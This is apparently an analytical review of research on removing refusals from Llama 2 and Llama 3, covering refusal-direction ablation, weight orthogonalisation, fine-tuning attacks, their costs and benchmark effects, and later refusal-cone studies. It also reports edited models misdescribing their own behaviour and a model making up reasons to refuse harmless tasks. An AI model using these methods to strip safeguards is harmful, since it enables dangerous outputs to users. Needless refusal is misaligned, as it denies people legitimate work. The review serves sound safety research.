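Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions from Alpaca, a public set of everyday tasks such as writing lists and explaining concepts. When asked for five books on machine learning, Gemma 7B refused, saying that such a list would be unethical and potentially harmful. When asked why gamification is important in education, it replied that gamification is addictive and has no place there. The model seemed to be making up reasons to refuse, and since these fitted the topic, it had evidently not just lost the ability to answer.

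### Writing the edit into the weights

Directional ablation, as described so far, needs special software that intervenes at every layer while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that a single edit to the weights has exactly the same effect. They call this edit weight orthogonalisation because it makes everything the model writes to the residual stream orthogonal (at right angles) to the refusal direction.

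The reason lies in how the stream builds up. It starts as an embedding $e$, a vector that the model looks up for each token, and grows by what the attention steps and MLPs add. The last thing each of them does is to multiply some internal vector $t$ by a matrix $W$, so the stream at any point is

$$x = e + W_1t_1 + W_2t_2 + \dots$$

If none of these terms has a component along $\hat{r}$, neither does their sum. It is therefore enough to edit the embeddings and the output matrices, once, with the same formula as before:

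$$e' = e - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}e \qquad\qquad W' = W - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}W$$

We can see that the result is the same model by comparing two copies running on the same prompt. One has the original weights, and software ablates its residual stream after every addition. The other has the edited weights and runs normally. Both start with the same vector, because ablating $e$ gives $e'$.

Now suppose that the two streams are still identical at some later point, with a vector $x$ that has no component along $\hat{r}$. The next attention step or MLP receives the same input in both copies, so it computes the same internal vector $t$. In the first copy, the original matrix adds $Wt$, and the software then ablates the sum:

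$$(x + Wt) - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}(x + Wt) = x + Wt - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}Wt$$

The term $\hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x$ has dropped out because $\hat{r}^{\top}x$ is zero. In the second copy, the edited matrix adds $W't$:

$$x + W't = x + Wt - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}Wt$$

The two results are equal, and again have no component along $\hat{r}$. The same reasoning applies to every later addition, up to the final layer. The two copies therefore agree on the probability of each possible next token, apart from tiny rounding errors.

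The direction from the earlier example and a small matrix confirm this:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} -0.8 & 1.28 \\ 0.6 & -0.96 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the internal vector $t = (1, 1)$, the original matrix gives $Wt = (3, 3)$, whose component along $\hat{r}$ is 4.2. Ablation subtracts $4.2\hat{r} = (2.52, 3.36)$, which leaves $(0.48, -0.36)$. The edited matrix gives the same vector directly.

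The edit has the same form as a LoRA correction of rank one, the smallest rank LoRA can use. The change to each matrix is $-\hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}W$, which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. In LoRA's notation, $B$ is $-\hat{r}$ and $A$ is $\hat{r}^{\top}W$. Fine-tuning would have to find $B$ and $A$ by repeated adjustment, but this method calculates them directly from the direction and the original weights. For Llama 3 8B, the entire change depends on the 4,096 numbers in $\hat{r}$.

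The edited model is no larger or slower than the original and needs no special software, as with a merged LoRA adapter. That made it easy to share, and hobbyists soon adopted the technique, which they called abliteration.

### Ablation and fine-tuning on the same model

Fine-tuning could already remove refusals, so Arditi and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 3 8B. Besides refusals and safety, they measured how well each version predicts text, using the average loss per token, which fine-tuning is designed to reduce. Lower is better. A loss of 2.35 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about $e^{-2.35}$, or just under 10%. They measured the loss separately on text from the Pile (a large and varied collection of writing), Alpaca's answers, and the original model's own answers to harmless requests.

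| Llama 3 8B | Original | Directional ablation | LoRA fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal score | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Safety score | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Loss on the Pile | 2.35 | 2.36 | 2.38 |
| Loss on Alpaca | 1.91 | 1.94 | 1.63 |
| Loss on the original's own answers | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.27 |

The two methods perform about equally on refusals, differing by one prompt in 100. Their safety scores differ by seven prompts, which suggests a real difference but could still be chance in so small a test. Fine-tuning may produce somewhat more answers that the filter flags as harmful, perhaps because it trains the model on examples of full compliance, while ablation only removes a cause of refusal.

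Neither method did much damage to general text prediction. On the Pile, ablation raised the loss by about 0.01, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by around 1%. The last row is a more sensitive test of whether the model still writes as it did before, although the original model has an advantage at predicting its own words. Ablation hardly changed this loss, and fine-tuning raised it by about a third. Fine-tuning gave a much lower loss on Alpaca, probably because the new examples moved the model towards the style of Alpaca's answers rather than because it became more capable.

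The researchers also tried subtracting the refusal vector at one layer of Llama 3 8B. This stopped refusals about as well as ablation did, but it more than doubled the loss on the model's own answers. That is to be expected, since subtraction also shifts the activations of harmless requests.

The two methods differ most in the data they need. The group needed 243 pairs of harmful requests and compliant answers for fine-tuning. Someone has to write such answers or get them from a model that does not refuse, and then check their quality. Ablation needed only harmful and harmless requests, and public test sets contain plenty of both. It also needs no gradients, because the model only has to process the prompts. This saves memory and avoids the failed training runs that Volkov's timings left out.

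The two methods differ less in cost. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of editing a 70B model at under $5 in compute, and Volkov's QLoRA run on the 70B cost under $2.50. Arditi and colleagues call their method "simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning" in the abstract of the NeurIPS version. The data requirements support the claim of simplicity, but the table compares results, not running times, so it doesn't support the claim of efficiency. Nanda had been more cautious in the comments on the April post by Arditi and colleagues, where he wanted more benchmarking before claiming with confidence that the method was cheaper.

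### Effects on knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness

A model can predict ordinary text well and still have lost some ability to reason, so Arditi and colleagues also ran standard benchmarks on the edited models. Llama 3 70B scored almost the same as before on three of the four benchmarks in the main comparison: it went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, from 71.8% to 71.5% on ARC and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. The 8B model lost about one point on MMLU and between one and two on GSM8K, while its ARC score hardly changed. Chance alone could produce changes of this size.

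In *Badllama 3*, Volkov estimated from 100 questions that directional ablation lowered the 8B's GSM8K score by 4.6 points. In the new results, which use the full test of over 1,300 problems, the fall was much smaller, so most of Volkov's figure was probably noise. The new results are not evidence about the larger losses he found after QLoRA and ReFT, because those methods change the model in different ways.

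The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model favours true answers over common misconceptions. The 70B model's score fell from 61.8% to 59.5%, and the 8B model's fell by about three points. The test has about 800 questions, so a fall of two or three points on one model could be chance, but Arditi and colleagues saw the score fall consistently across the models they edited. Earlier researchers had also seen it fall when they fine-tuned safety training away.

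The group's explanation is that TruthfulQA comes close to the subjects that models learn to refuse, since its categories include conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. A model trained to be wary of such topics may also be less likely to agree with false claims about them, so an edit that removes the wariness could lead it to answer some questions incorrectly. This is plausible, but the scores are equally consistent with the direction carrying some information about truth or doubt as well as about refusal. Deciding between the two explanations would require a test on false claims unrelated to sensitive subjects. If scores fell only on the sensitive questions, the group's explanation would look much stronger.

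In either case, the fall is small compared with the change in refusals, but it is a reason to doubt that the edit removes only refusal. People who ask an edited model ordinary questions may get slightly worse answers on subjects where falsehoods are common.

### What the edit leaves in place

An edit could lower the refusal score merely by preventing the model from producing phrases such as "I cannot", because phrase matching would then find no refusals even if the model were still inclined to refuse. Arditi and colleagues checked for this by asking an edited model to produce standard refusal phrases, and it did so without difficulty. The edit left the model able to produce these phrases but removed its tendency to use them in response to harmful requests. The fall in the safety score supports the same conclusion, since a model that had lost only its stock phrases could have declined in other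 words.

However, when the researchers asked the edited model how it deals with harmful requests, its description did not match what it did. A possible explanation is that models learn to describe their rules separately from learning to follow them, so an edit can remove the behaviour without changing the description. The evidence consists of sample conversations, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are. But it does show that asking a downloaded model whether it refuses harmful requests is not a reliable way to find out whether someone has edited it.

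The group also looked for the direction in base models, which have had no safety training. They took the refusal direction from each chat model, ran harmful and harmless requests through the corresponding base model, and measured how closely the base model's activations lined up with it. The measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles:

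$$\cos(x, r) = \frac{r^{\top}x}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

Even in the base models, harmful requests lined up with the direction more closely than harmless ones did, so safety training does not seem to create it. A model apparently learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones while learning to predict text, and safety training then teaches it to refuse the harmful ones. If so, safety training may have had to add little more than a link between recognizing harm and refusing, which would help explain why such a small edit can undo months of the developer's work.

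The comparison shows that the direction is present in a base model, but not that the base model uses it to refuse. Some recent base models do decline harmful requests when the prompt looks like a chat. Internet text collected since late 2022 contains many of ChatGPT's replies, including refusals, so a direction found in a base model trained on that text could come partly from OpenAI's safety training.

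Adversarial suffixes provide some evidence that the direction matters outside these edits. They are strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply when added to a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues studied one such suffix on the smallest Qwen model. The direction remained strong at the tokens of the request itself but was much weaker at the marker tokens that follow the suffix. The suffix had drawn the model's attention away from the harmful words, so less of the signal reached the point where the answer begins. A random string of the same length had a far smaller effect. The suffix therefore seems to work partly by suppressing the same direction that ablation erases, without any change to the weights.

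In 2024 it was still unclear how a model computes the direction from the words of a request. Arditi and others later traced the direction back to activity in earlier layers in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, by calculating which changes to that activity would alter the direction most. For a prompt about hugging, the strongest influence was a feature associated with sexual content, so the refusal signal in that example depended on something more specific than a general sense of harm. A mistake at this early stage might lead a model to refuse an innocent question.

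### The authors' own limits

Arditi and colleagues describe their paper as an existence proof. They show that a direction with these effects exists in each of the 13 models, but do not claim to have found the best way to extract it. Their selection method relies on several rules of thumb, and a cleaner direction might lower TruthfulQA scores less or stop more refusals. They also warn that the finding may not hold for models they did not test, especially larger ones, closed commercial ones and future ones trained by other methods.

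They are also cautious about the name. "Refusal direction" describes the effect of adding or removing the direction, and the underlying concept might be harm, danger, or something with no simple description in words. The paper's title makes a stronger claim, which later researchers have disputed. *Minionese* (2026) reviews work that found families of directions able to control refusal and a separate direction for harmfulness. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports different directions for different kinds of refusal.

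The group also considers each of its measures of coherence flawed, so it used several. It based its account of adversarial suffixes on one model and one suffix.

Arditi and colleagues slightly revised their position on publishing the method between their April post and the final paper. In the post, they wrote that they did not think it introduced new risk, because fine-tuning could already remove refusals cheaply and the base models were public anyway. In the paper, they accept that it makes removing refusals marginally easier, but maintain that it does not substantially change the risks of releasing a model's weights. Their own comparison supports the claim about fine-tuning for Llama 3 8B, where training on 243 examples had already brought the refusal score to zero.

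## How far the 2024 results went beyond those on Llama 2

Researchers had removed most of Llama 2's refusals before Llama 3 existed. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and four papers from that October describe how short fine-tuning runs undid its safety training. The 2024 work on Llama 3 is an advance only if it was cheaper, easier or more informative than the 2023 work.

Meta put a great deal of work into Llama 2's refusals. *Llama 2* describes three stages of safety training. The model first learned to imitate safe answers to adversarial prompts. Next, a separate model scored its answers for safety, and further training made high-scoring answers more likely. Finally, engineers put an instruction to be safe and responsible in front of prompts, collected the more cautious answers that resulted, and trained the model to give them without the instruction. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023)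 report in *BadLlama* that Meta hired over 350 people for the first stage alone. Lermen and colleagues point out that Meta's paper covers this work in detail but does not discuss the risk that users would fine-tune the refusals away.

### Four studies from October 2023

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful questions with answers. They then asked each model 200 harmful questions from three categories that the training examples did not cover. The original Llama 2 7B and 13B gave no harmful answers. After fine-tuning, the 7B gave harmful answers to 98.5% of the questions and the 13B to 99.5%. With only 50 training examples, the 13B still reached 93%.

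The training examples were all in English, but the modified 13B model also gave harmful answers to 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The training seems to have weakened a general tendency to refuse, because 100 English examples could hardly have taught the model what to answer in other languages and on other subjects. MMLU scores changed by less than half a point on both models. The 13B's score on maths problems fell from 43.1% to 40.6%.

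Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on as few as ten harmful examples, which took five updates to the weights. They tested the model on 330 prompts based on the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The share of answers rated 5 rose from 0.3% to 50% after training on ten examples, and to 80% after training on 100.

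Qi and colleagues also weakened refusals with ten examples that contained nothing harmful but trained the model to put obedience first. When they prompted the model in the same style, up to 72.1% of its answers to harmful requests received the top harmfulness rating. Ordinary customisation had a much smaller effect, with one pass through Alpaca's everyday tasks raising the rate from 0.3% to 16.1%.

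Gade and colleagues posted their paper on 31 October. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on a much larger dataset and called the result BadLlama. Fine-tuning reduced the refusal rate on AdvBench from 99.0% to 2.1%, measured by matching stock phrases. They considered AdvBench a poor test because 24 of its 520 prompts were variations on how to build a bomb, so they wrote RefusalBench, which has 783 prompts in seven categories.

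Three contractors judged the RefusalBench answers without knowing which model had written them, and disagreed on only 3%. They found that BadLlama followed about 99.5% of the instructions in most categories and 90% of those that asked for hate speech. Another rater judged BadLlama's answers to be between moderately and very helpful. This is better evidence than phrase matching because a person checked that the answers were of some use.

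Gade and colleagues also tested WizardLM-uncensored, a version of Llama 2 13B that other developers had trained to lack guardrails and published on Hugging Face. It refused 13.3% of the AdvBench prompts, more than BadLlama did. By late 2023, people could therefore download a Llama 2 model with few refusals.

Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned the largest model, Llama 2 70B, which Yang and colleagues had left for later because of hardware limits. Using QLoRA on a single processor, they reduced its refusals on RefusalBench from 744 of 783 prompts (95%) to 5 (0.6%). They counted the original model's refusals by phrase matching alone, but for the modified model a person also read every answer and added any refusals that phrase matching had missed. If phrase matching also missed some of the original model's refusals, the true fall was larger. The model's score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU and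 from 0.82 to 0.83 on the common-sense test HellaSwag.

An extra 103 copyright prompts tested whether the effect would spread to a subject absent from the training data. With these included, the modified 70B model refused 1.9% of all 886 prompts, which implies about 12 refusals on copyright, a low rate but higher than on the other subjects.

The original Llama 2 models were also less secure than a 95% refusal rate suggests. Lermen and colleagues found that a simple rewording of the prompts, with the system prompt left blank, cut the original models' refusal rates on AdvBench to between 35% and 55%. Fine-tuning still made a large difference, since the fine-tuned 7B and 70B models refused none of the reworded prompts.

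### The two years side by side

The table compares three of the 2023 studies with the two main ones from 2024. The refusals row gives the share of harmful prompts that each model refused or otherwise failed to carry out, before and after the change.

| | Yang and colleagues, 2023 | Gade and colleagues, 2023 | Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Volkov, 2024 (QLoRA) | Arditi and colleagues, 2024 (ablation) |
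|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 7B and 13B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3 8B and 70B | Llama 3 8B and 70B |
| Cost | Not stated | Under $200 for training | Under $200 for data and processor | Under $0.50 and $2.50 for processor | Under $5 for a 70B model |
| Time | Up to 1 GPU-hour | Tens of hours | Not stated | 5 and 45 minutes | About an hour for the largest models |
| Data | 100 questions with answers | About 18,000 questions with answers | About 5,000 questions with answers | The 2023 datasets of 18,000 and 5,000 | 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests, no answers |
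| Skill | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning, making a large dataset | QLoRA, making a dataset | QLoRA with ready-made data | Working with a model's activations |
| Refusals | 100% to 1.5% (7B) and 0.5% (13B) | 99% to 2.1% | 95% to 0.6% | 89% to 7% (8B), 79% to 3% (70B) | 95% to 1% (8B) |
| Ability | MMLU unchanged, 13B slightly worse at maths | Slightly worse on most of eight tests | MMLU and HellaSwag unchanged | Little change except in maths | Little change except on TruthfulQA |

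The refusal rates come from five combinations of prompts and judges, so the differences among the low rates mean little. Llama 3 8B's 7% does not show that it retained more refusal behaviour than Llama 2 70B, whose rate was 0.6%.

The skill required is the hardest factor to assess, because specialists did all the work and none of these studies tested whether a beginner could repeat it. Fine-tuning was already routine in 2023, and Qi and colleagues followed Meta's published instructions for customising Llama 2. The first person to carry out ablation needs more skill, because they have to understand what happens inside the model.

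The table shows that results improved little in 2024. By the end of October 2023, refusals were already close to zero on all three sizes of Llama 2, with little loss of ability, so any improvement in 2024 has to be in the upper rows.

### Where the fall in cost came from

Volkov writes that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. He measured only the 2024 figure himself.

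The figure for 2022 does not come from an attempt to remove safety training at all. Volkov took it from the Alpaca project, in which Stanford researchers used 24 GPU-hours to teach the 7B version of Meta's first Llama model to follow instructions. That model had no refusals to remove. He then scaled the time up to the 65B version:

$$\frac{65}{7} \times 24 \approx 223 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

His own reference list also dates Alpaca to 2023, so the estimate says little about what anyone could do in 2022.

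For 2023, Volkov cites private communication about BadLlama. He says that the comparison is between models with MMLU scores similar to Llama 3 8B's, but BadLlama's starting point does not fit that description. In the tests by Arditi and colleagues, Llama 2 13B scored 53.6% on MMLU and Llama 3 8B scored 65.8%. The smaller model makes the trend look steeper. Scaling Alpaca's time to 13B instead of 65B gives

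$$\frac{13}{7} \times 24 \approx 45 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

which is already "tens of hours". The apparent fall between 2022 and 2023 could therefore come entirely from the switch to a smaller model.

Tens of hours was also far more than the job required in 2023. Yang and colleagues needed no more than one GPU-hour for their 100 examples, which would be under eight minutes if all eight GPUs in their machine ran at once. Volkov fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on thousands of examples in five minutes on one GPU.

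The two $200 budgets also cover different things. Gade and colleagues' $200 covered only training, which at $1.50 per GPU-hour allows up to 133 hours. Lermen and colleagues' $200 covered generating the training data as well as renting the GPU, and they describe it as the budget for several models. Volkov's $0.50 and $2.50 cover only GPU time, and he used datasets that the other two projects had produced.

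The cost appears to have fallen 400-fold if $200 is compared with $0.50, and 80-fold if it is compared with $2.50. But all three figures are upper limits, and the 80-fold ratio also compares a whole project with one part of a later one. If, for example, $150 of the earlier budget went on data and other models, the cost of training the 70B fell 20-fold. Lermen and colleagues do not break the budget down, so the true ratio is unknown. In a June 2024 summary of his project, Volkov went further and contrasted tens of GPU-hours and $200 with 30 minutes and $0. The cost was $0 because Google offered some computing for free.

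The savings also did not depend mainly on inventions made after October 2023. Gade and colleagues write that they used no parameter-efficient methods, meaning that they adjusted every weight, but Volkov describes the same run as QLoRA. If Gade and colleagues are right, part of the savings came from adopting QLoRA, which dates from May 2023 and which Lermen and colleagues were already using. The memory technique that Volkov credits with an eightfold saving dates from 2022, and an improved version appeared in July 2023. According to Volkov, an additional experiment by Lermen and colleagues on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, took only tens of minutes.

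A fairer estimate for small models compares one GPU-hour for Llama 2 7B with five minutes for Llama 3 8B. At $1.50 an hour, the cost fell from at most $1.50 to about 13 cents, or roughly twelvefold. The comparison is rough because the Llama 2 run adjusted all the weights using 100 examples, while the Llama 3 run trained a small adapter on thousands. Arditi and colleagues provide a check on the Llama 3 figure, having fine-tuned the 8B model on 243 examples in about ten minutes on one processor.

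In 2023, Qi and colleagues paid OpenAI less than $0.20, one of the lowest prices on record, to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on ten harmful examples. Afterwards, 88.8% of the model's answers to their harmful prompts received the highest harmfulness rating. OpenAI kept the weights private but let customers fine-tune the model through its service.

Training became cheaper between 2023 and 2024, but this matters less than it might seem, because a hobbyist could already afford to undo Llama 2 13B's safety training in 2023. Doing so cost $200, less than 0.04% of the roughly $553,000 of computing that Gade and colleagues estimate the model's original training used.

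### One method on both generations

Both the methods and the models changed between the two years, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to the difference in results. Arditi and colleagues come closest to separating the two. They applied directional ablation to all three sizes of Llama 2 and both sizes of Llama 3, and tested each model on the same 100 JailbreakBench prompts. In both generations, ablation reduced refusals and led to unsafe answers. Llama 2 therefore already had the weakness they exploited in Llama 3, although nobody had used it this way when Llama 2 came out.

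Their HarmBench results for Llama 2 give more detail. These are attack success rates on 159 prompts, in per cent:

| Model | Original, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |

The edited Llama 2 70B carried out only about 7 of the 159 requests with the default system prompt, compared with about 100 without it. To check whether this was specific to one prompt, Arditi and colleagues tried 12 variations on the edited 7B, including an empty prompt and several that prioritised safety. The success rate averaged 30.0%, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, compared with 76.7% and 5.9 points for an edited Qwen 7B. Such instructions apparently affect Llama 2 more than Qwen, even after the edit.

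For their 2023 results, Lermen and colleagues generally used a short system prompt that only told the model to be helpful. The five refusals they recorded in 783 prompts are therefore weak evidence of how the modified 70B would have behaved under Meta's stricter instructions.

*Badllama 3* reports higher compliance for Llama 3 than the last column shows for Llama 2, but the difference could come from how the tests were set up. Volkov ran HarmBench on Llama 3 models that Arditi and colleagues had edited, and both sizes complied with 94% of the prompts outside copyright, compared with 61% to 80% for Llama 2. Arditi and colleagues used only stand-alone requests, while Volkov's percentages imply that a third of his prompts came with a supporting passage. He also doesn't say which system prompt he used, and on Llama 2 that choice alone changed the result by 54 to 59 points, which is more than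 the gap between the generations.

### Did Llama 3 resist better or worse?

A few figures from the search for the refusal direction can be compared across models because they came from the same procedure. For each model, Arditi and colleagues ablated the chosen direction and calculated the average log-odds of refusal on harmful requests, judged by the first word of the answer.

| Model | Log-odds of a refusal after ablation |
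|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −5.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | −4.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | −4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | −9.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | −7.8 |

A log-odds of −4.4 corresponds to odds of about 1 to 80, and −9.7 to about 1 to 16,000. Ablation left both generations unlikely to open with a refusal, Llama 3 even more so than Llama 2. This hints that Llama 3 was more susceptible to this edit.

It is only a hint, because the measure concerns a single word. A model can begin differently and still decline, and Llama 3 may simply start its answers more uniformly than Llama 2 does. The values also depend on how good a direction the search found. When Arditi and colleagues added the direction to harmless requests, the log-odds of a refusal reached 5.2 in Llama 2 70B but only 0.1 in Llama 3 70B. If a strong effect on refusals indicated weak safety training, this result would suggest that Llama 2 had the weaker training,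 the opposite of what the first result suggests.

The fine-tuning results are even less useful for comparing the two generations, because both ended up refusing almost nothing. Yang and colleagues brought Llama 2 13B to 99.5% compliance with 100 examples, and Arditi and colleagues brought Llama 3 8B's refusal score to zero with 243. These final scores don't show which model was harder to change.

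A useful test would fine-tune Llama 2 and Llama 3 on the same examples, starting with very few and adding more, and record how many each model needed before its refusals fell by half. Qi and colleagues have already tested Llama 2 with 10, 50 and 100 examples, and Yang and colleagues with 50, 100, 500 and 2,000. Someone would have to repeat one of these series on Llama 3 with the same judge.

Two groups fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, but one reports a success rate of 80.0% and the other 98.5%. The model and the number of examples were the same, so the gap must come from the choice of examples, the training, the test questions or the judge. A gap of that size between Llama 2 in one paper and Llama 3 in another would therefore be no evidence that the models differ.

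The original models differed in how often they refused. Llama 2 carried out almost none of the HarmBench requests under its default system prompt, while the original Llama 3 8B complied with 11% of Volkov's set and the 70B with 21%. This may be partly due to the difference in prompts and partly deliberate, since Meta wanted Llama 3 to refuse fewer harmless requests. But how often a model refuses is separate from how hard it is to make it stop. Llama 2 7B largely stopped refusing after five updates to its weights.

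These studies therefore provide no good evidence that Meta's extra year of work made the refusals harder to remove. The only good evidence that it made them easier to remove is the log-odds after ablation.

### An old weakness with a new explanation

The 2024 results can be read as a repetition of those on Llama 2, and the researchers' own words partly support this reading. Volkov presents his paper as the third in a series that began with BadLlama, and Arditi and colleagues write that it was already widely known that fine-tuning could remove a model's refusals. On this reading, Llama 3 was the next model to show a weakness that every open-weight chat model was likely to have, and the main news was the lower cost.

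The argument that the 2024 results added something new to those on Llama 2 depends on ablation. Ablation needs no harmful answers and no training, and it offers an explanation of why refusals are so easy to remove. These three advantages differ greatly in importance.

Removing refusals without harmful answers was not new in 2024. In 2023 Qi and colleagues had already removed most of Llama 2 7B's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples that contained nothing harmful. Their method still required written answers, which ablation does not, but this saves little work. Yang and colleagues had generated their answers automatically with existing language models and then checked 100 pairs by hand.

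Ablation saves memory by avoiding training, but it doesn't clearly save time. Arditi and colleagues took about an hour to choose the direction for the largest models because they had to test many candidates, while Volkov fine-tuned Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes. The hardware may have differed, so these times don't show which method is faster.

The 2024 results mainly added an explanation of what breaks when a model stops refusing. The 2023 studies had shown only that refusals were fragile. Qi and colleagues reasonably guessed from the tiny number of updates that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". But fine-tuning adjusts many weights at once, and comparing a model before and after does not reveal which changes mattered. Arditi and colleagues tied refusal to a single direction in the model's activations by removing and adding that direction.

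The explanation also helps account for adversarial suffixes, and it gives developers who want sturdier refusals a specific part of the model to examine. Lermen and colleagues had mentioned that early attempts to locate the parts of a model responsible for safety might lead to more robust training.

These results are not specific to Llama 3. Arditi and Obeso began their work on refusal in 2023 with Llama 2 7B, and the finished method worked on models from several other companies. Llama 3 failed in the same way as Llama 2, and ablation was a second way to cause that failure. The important evidence for deciding whether to release a model's weights had been available since October 2023, when it was already known that a small budget and at most a few hundred examples were enough to remove refusals. The 2024 results were mainly useful to people trying to understand refusal or to build refusals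 that would survive such edits.

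## Later tests of whether one direction explains refusal

Researchers disagree about the claim in Arditi and colleagues' title, that a single direction mediates refusal, partly because it can mean three different things.

The claim that one direction explains refusal can mean that erasing a single direction is enough to stop a model refusing. A researcher can show this by finding one direction that works, even if others would work too. The failure of a badly chosen direction is only weak evidence against the claim.

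The claim that one direction explains refusal can also mean that the model represents refusal in only one dimension. Successful ablation can't show this, because refusal might depend on several directions and fail when any one of them is removed. The claim would be false if even one other direction in the residual stream independently influenced refusal.

The claim that one direction explains refusal can also mean that the direction represents refusing, rather than the harmfulness of the request. Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so ordinary prompts can't show which of the two it represents. A test needs exceptions, such as harmless requests that the model refuses.

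### Does erasing one direction stop refusal?

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) repeated the ablation of Llama 3 8B with a larger set of prompts. Ablating the difference-in-means direction raised the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 2.9% to 79.7%. The rate rose from 1.2% to 81.5% on StrongREJECT and from 14.0% to 73.0% on SORRY-Bench, two other sets of harmful requests.

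In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) found that erasing one direction raised the attack success rate on Llama 3 8B from zero to only 15.1% on 159 HarmBench prompts. But the model that Arditi and colleagues had edited themselves scored 94% in Volkov's HarmBench test, excluding copyright prompts. Volkov used a different mix of prompts, but that hardly explains a gap of 79 points.

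A weak direction probably explains more of it. Piras and colleagues took theirs from a single marker token, while Arditi and colleagues compared candidates from several. Piras and colleagues also could not reproduce the 22.6% that Arditi and colleagues had measured for an edited Llama 2 7B; they got zero. Their test conditions may have contributed too, since a direction found by Wollschläger's own method scored only 32.1% on Llama 3 8B when Piras and colleagues tested it.

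Editing only part of a model can also leave some refusals in place. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes an edit to the output matrices of one layer. The edit ended all refusals in a Qwen model and in OLMo, a model from the research institute Ai2, but only cut a Llama model's refusal rate from 90% to 47.5%. Arditi and colleagues had edited every layer. The Llama result suggests that several of that model's layers write the refusal signal, but they could all write it along the same direction.

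### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues searched for directions using gradient descent rather than by averaging activations. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until it met much the same requirements that Arditi and colleagues had set for their candidates.

On Llama 3 8B, the direction they found worked about as well as the difference in means, with 80.3% success on JailbreakBench. It lowered the model's TruthfulQA score from 52.8% to 51.0%, while the difference in means lowered it to 48.7%. The loss was also smaller in all six other models they tested. Arditi and colleagues had left open whether a cleaner direction would harm truthfulness less. Apparently it does, so the difference in means seems to include something besides refusal.

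The researchers then searched for whole regions of directions. They looked for $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length 1 such that every mixture of them with non-negative weights also controls refusal:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

This region is called a concept cone. With two vectors, it is the quarter of a plane between them. Negative weights are not allowed because they would turn a push towards refusal into a push away from it.

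To test a cone, they drew 256 random directions from it and erased each one separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, including Llama 3 8B. As the number of dimensions increased, more of the sampled directions had little effect. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their residual streams have more room for perpendicular directions.

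This is strong evidence that the refusal direction is not unique, but weaker evidence that refusal has several separate causes. If $b_1$ and $b_2$ each carried a signal that could trigger refusal on its own, the model would still refuse after one was erased. Erasing either one stops refusal, so either refusal requires both signals or erasing one also disturbs the other.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

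It is tempting to assume that perpendicular directions act independently. If $r$ and $v$ are perpendicular, erasing $v$ leaves the component along $r$ untouched:

$$r^{\top}\big(x - v\,v^{\top}x\big) = r^{\top}x$$

Erasing a direction $v$ leaves the component along a perpendicular direction $r$ unchanged only at the point of the edit, because later layers compute new updates from the edited stream. Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along $v$ and 0 along $r$, and a later layer adds the component along $v$ to the component along $r$. In the normal model, the component along $r$ becomes 3. If someone erases $v$ first, the component along $r$ stays at 0.

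Wollschläger and colleagues saw this kind of interaction in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, erased each direction in turn, and measured how closely the activations aligned with the other. In later layers, erasing either direction reduced the activations' alignment with the other.

They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if erasing $\mu$ does not change how closely the activations line up with $\lambda$ at any layer $l$,

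$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}, \lambda\big)$$

and the same holds with the two directions exchanged. Here $x^{(l)}_{\mathrm{abl}(\mu)}$ is the activation in a run with $\mu$ erased throughout.

A search with this condition still found several directions that controlled refusal much better than random vectors did. Each new direction had to be independent of all the earlier ones, and the success rate declined as more were added. On Gemma 2 2B, erasing several of these directions worked better than erasing one, and erasing four worked better than erasing the difference-in-means direction. Erasing several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain, so the improvement did not come only from erasing more directions.

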